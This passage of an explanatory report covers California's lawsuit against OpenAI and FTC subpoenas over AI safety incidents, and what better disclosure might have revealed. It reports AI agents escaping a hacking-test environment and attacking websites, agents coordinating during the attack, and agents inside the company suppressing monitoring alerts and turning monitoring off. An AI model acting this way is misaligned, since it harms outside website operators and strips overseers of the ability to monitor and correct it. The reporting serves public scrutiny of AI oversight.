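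Informal auditors cannot issue subpoenas. The state's subpoenas produced at least one important fact, the admission of more than 80 incidents, but Bonta alleges that they produced little else. By his account, OpenAI answered them with publicly available information, its own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described some of the incidents in general terms. If he is right, state investigators were for a while reading much the same documents as the public.

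These are one side's allegations in a lawsuit, and no court has ruled on them. Pusateri told Boone that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published since the attack. His quoted reply doesn't address the number of incidents.

The lawsuit relies on California's general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, but OpenAI's published documents still matter because Bonta argues that its public assurances about monitoring and secure test environments were misleading. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI failed to run the continuous monitoring its own Preparedness Framework calls for. Whether the framework required this for internal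 hacking tests will presumably be disputed, as its wording was in February. But without a published promise, the state would have had a harder time arguing that anyone had been misled.

The fines may be small. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, which would total $400,000 if a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations. The court might count violations differently, for example by the number of people misled. The state also wants a court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices, which could cost far more. Now that California has sued, it can ask a judge to compel OpenAI to produce the records it says the subpoenas failed to get.

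In *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), CBS News reported that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, had confirmed sending subpoenas to both companies. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. Such investigations are normally confidential, so the public may not see what the companies hand over unless the agency brings a case.

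### Which failures better documents could have revealed

OpenAI could easily have told readers several important facts before July. It knew that it didn't run its reasoning monitors on these hacking tests and that the models took the tests without many of the usual protections. Readers would have seen the gap if each system card had included a short table listing the kinds of internal work and which of them the company monitors.

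OpenAI could also have published more about the test. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, about 22%, and some of those may have been impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the attack. A specialist who knew that a fifth of the test might be unsolvable could have asked what a very persistent model does when it can't succeed and has no good way to stop.

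Publishing such a table might have helped even if nobody read it. Somebody at OpenAI would have had to write "not monitored" next to "hacking tests" and get colleagues to approve it, and one of them might well have suggested turning the monitors on. Supporters of disclosure hope for this effect, though there is no way to know whether it would have happened here.

No document could have revealed the software flaws that let the models out, because OpenAI didn't know about them. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the environment. Finding the flaws would have taken skilled people trying to break out of it, with access that no company gives to the public. One team did know about the warnings in May, but the people who needed to know apparently didn't. Interviews might have uncovered those warnings, as might a rule requiring staff to report such observations to someone with the authority to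 stop a test.

A better template wouldn't have produced an honest count of incidents either, or a reliable account of who noticed the attack first. A company under investigation has reasons to describe these things favourably, and outsiders can correct its account only if they have the records or help from someone who has seen them.

OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training and testing where models at Sol's level or above use tools. When responders receive one of the most serious alerts, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Readers can check later system cards against this promise, but only someone with the alert logs can tell whether staff follow it. The monitors also need checking, because in early October, according to the complaint, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had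 been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off.
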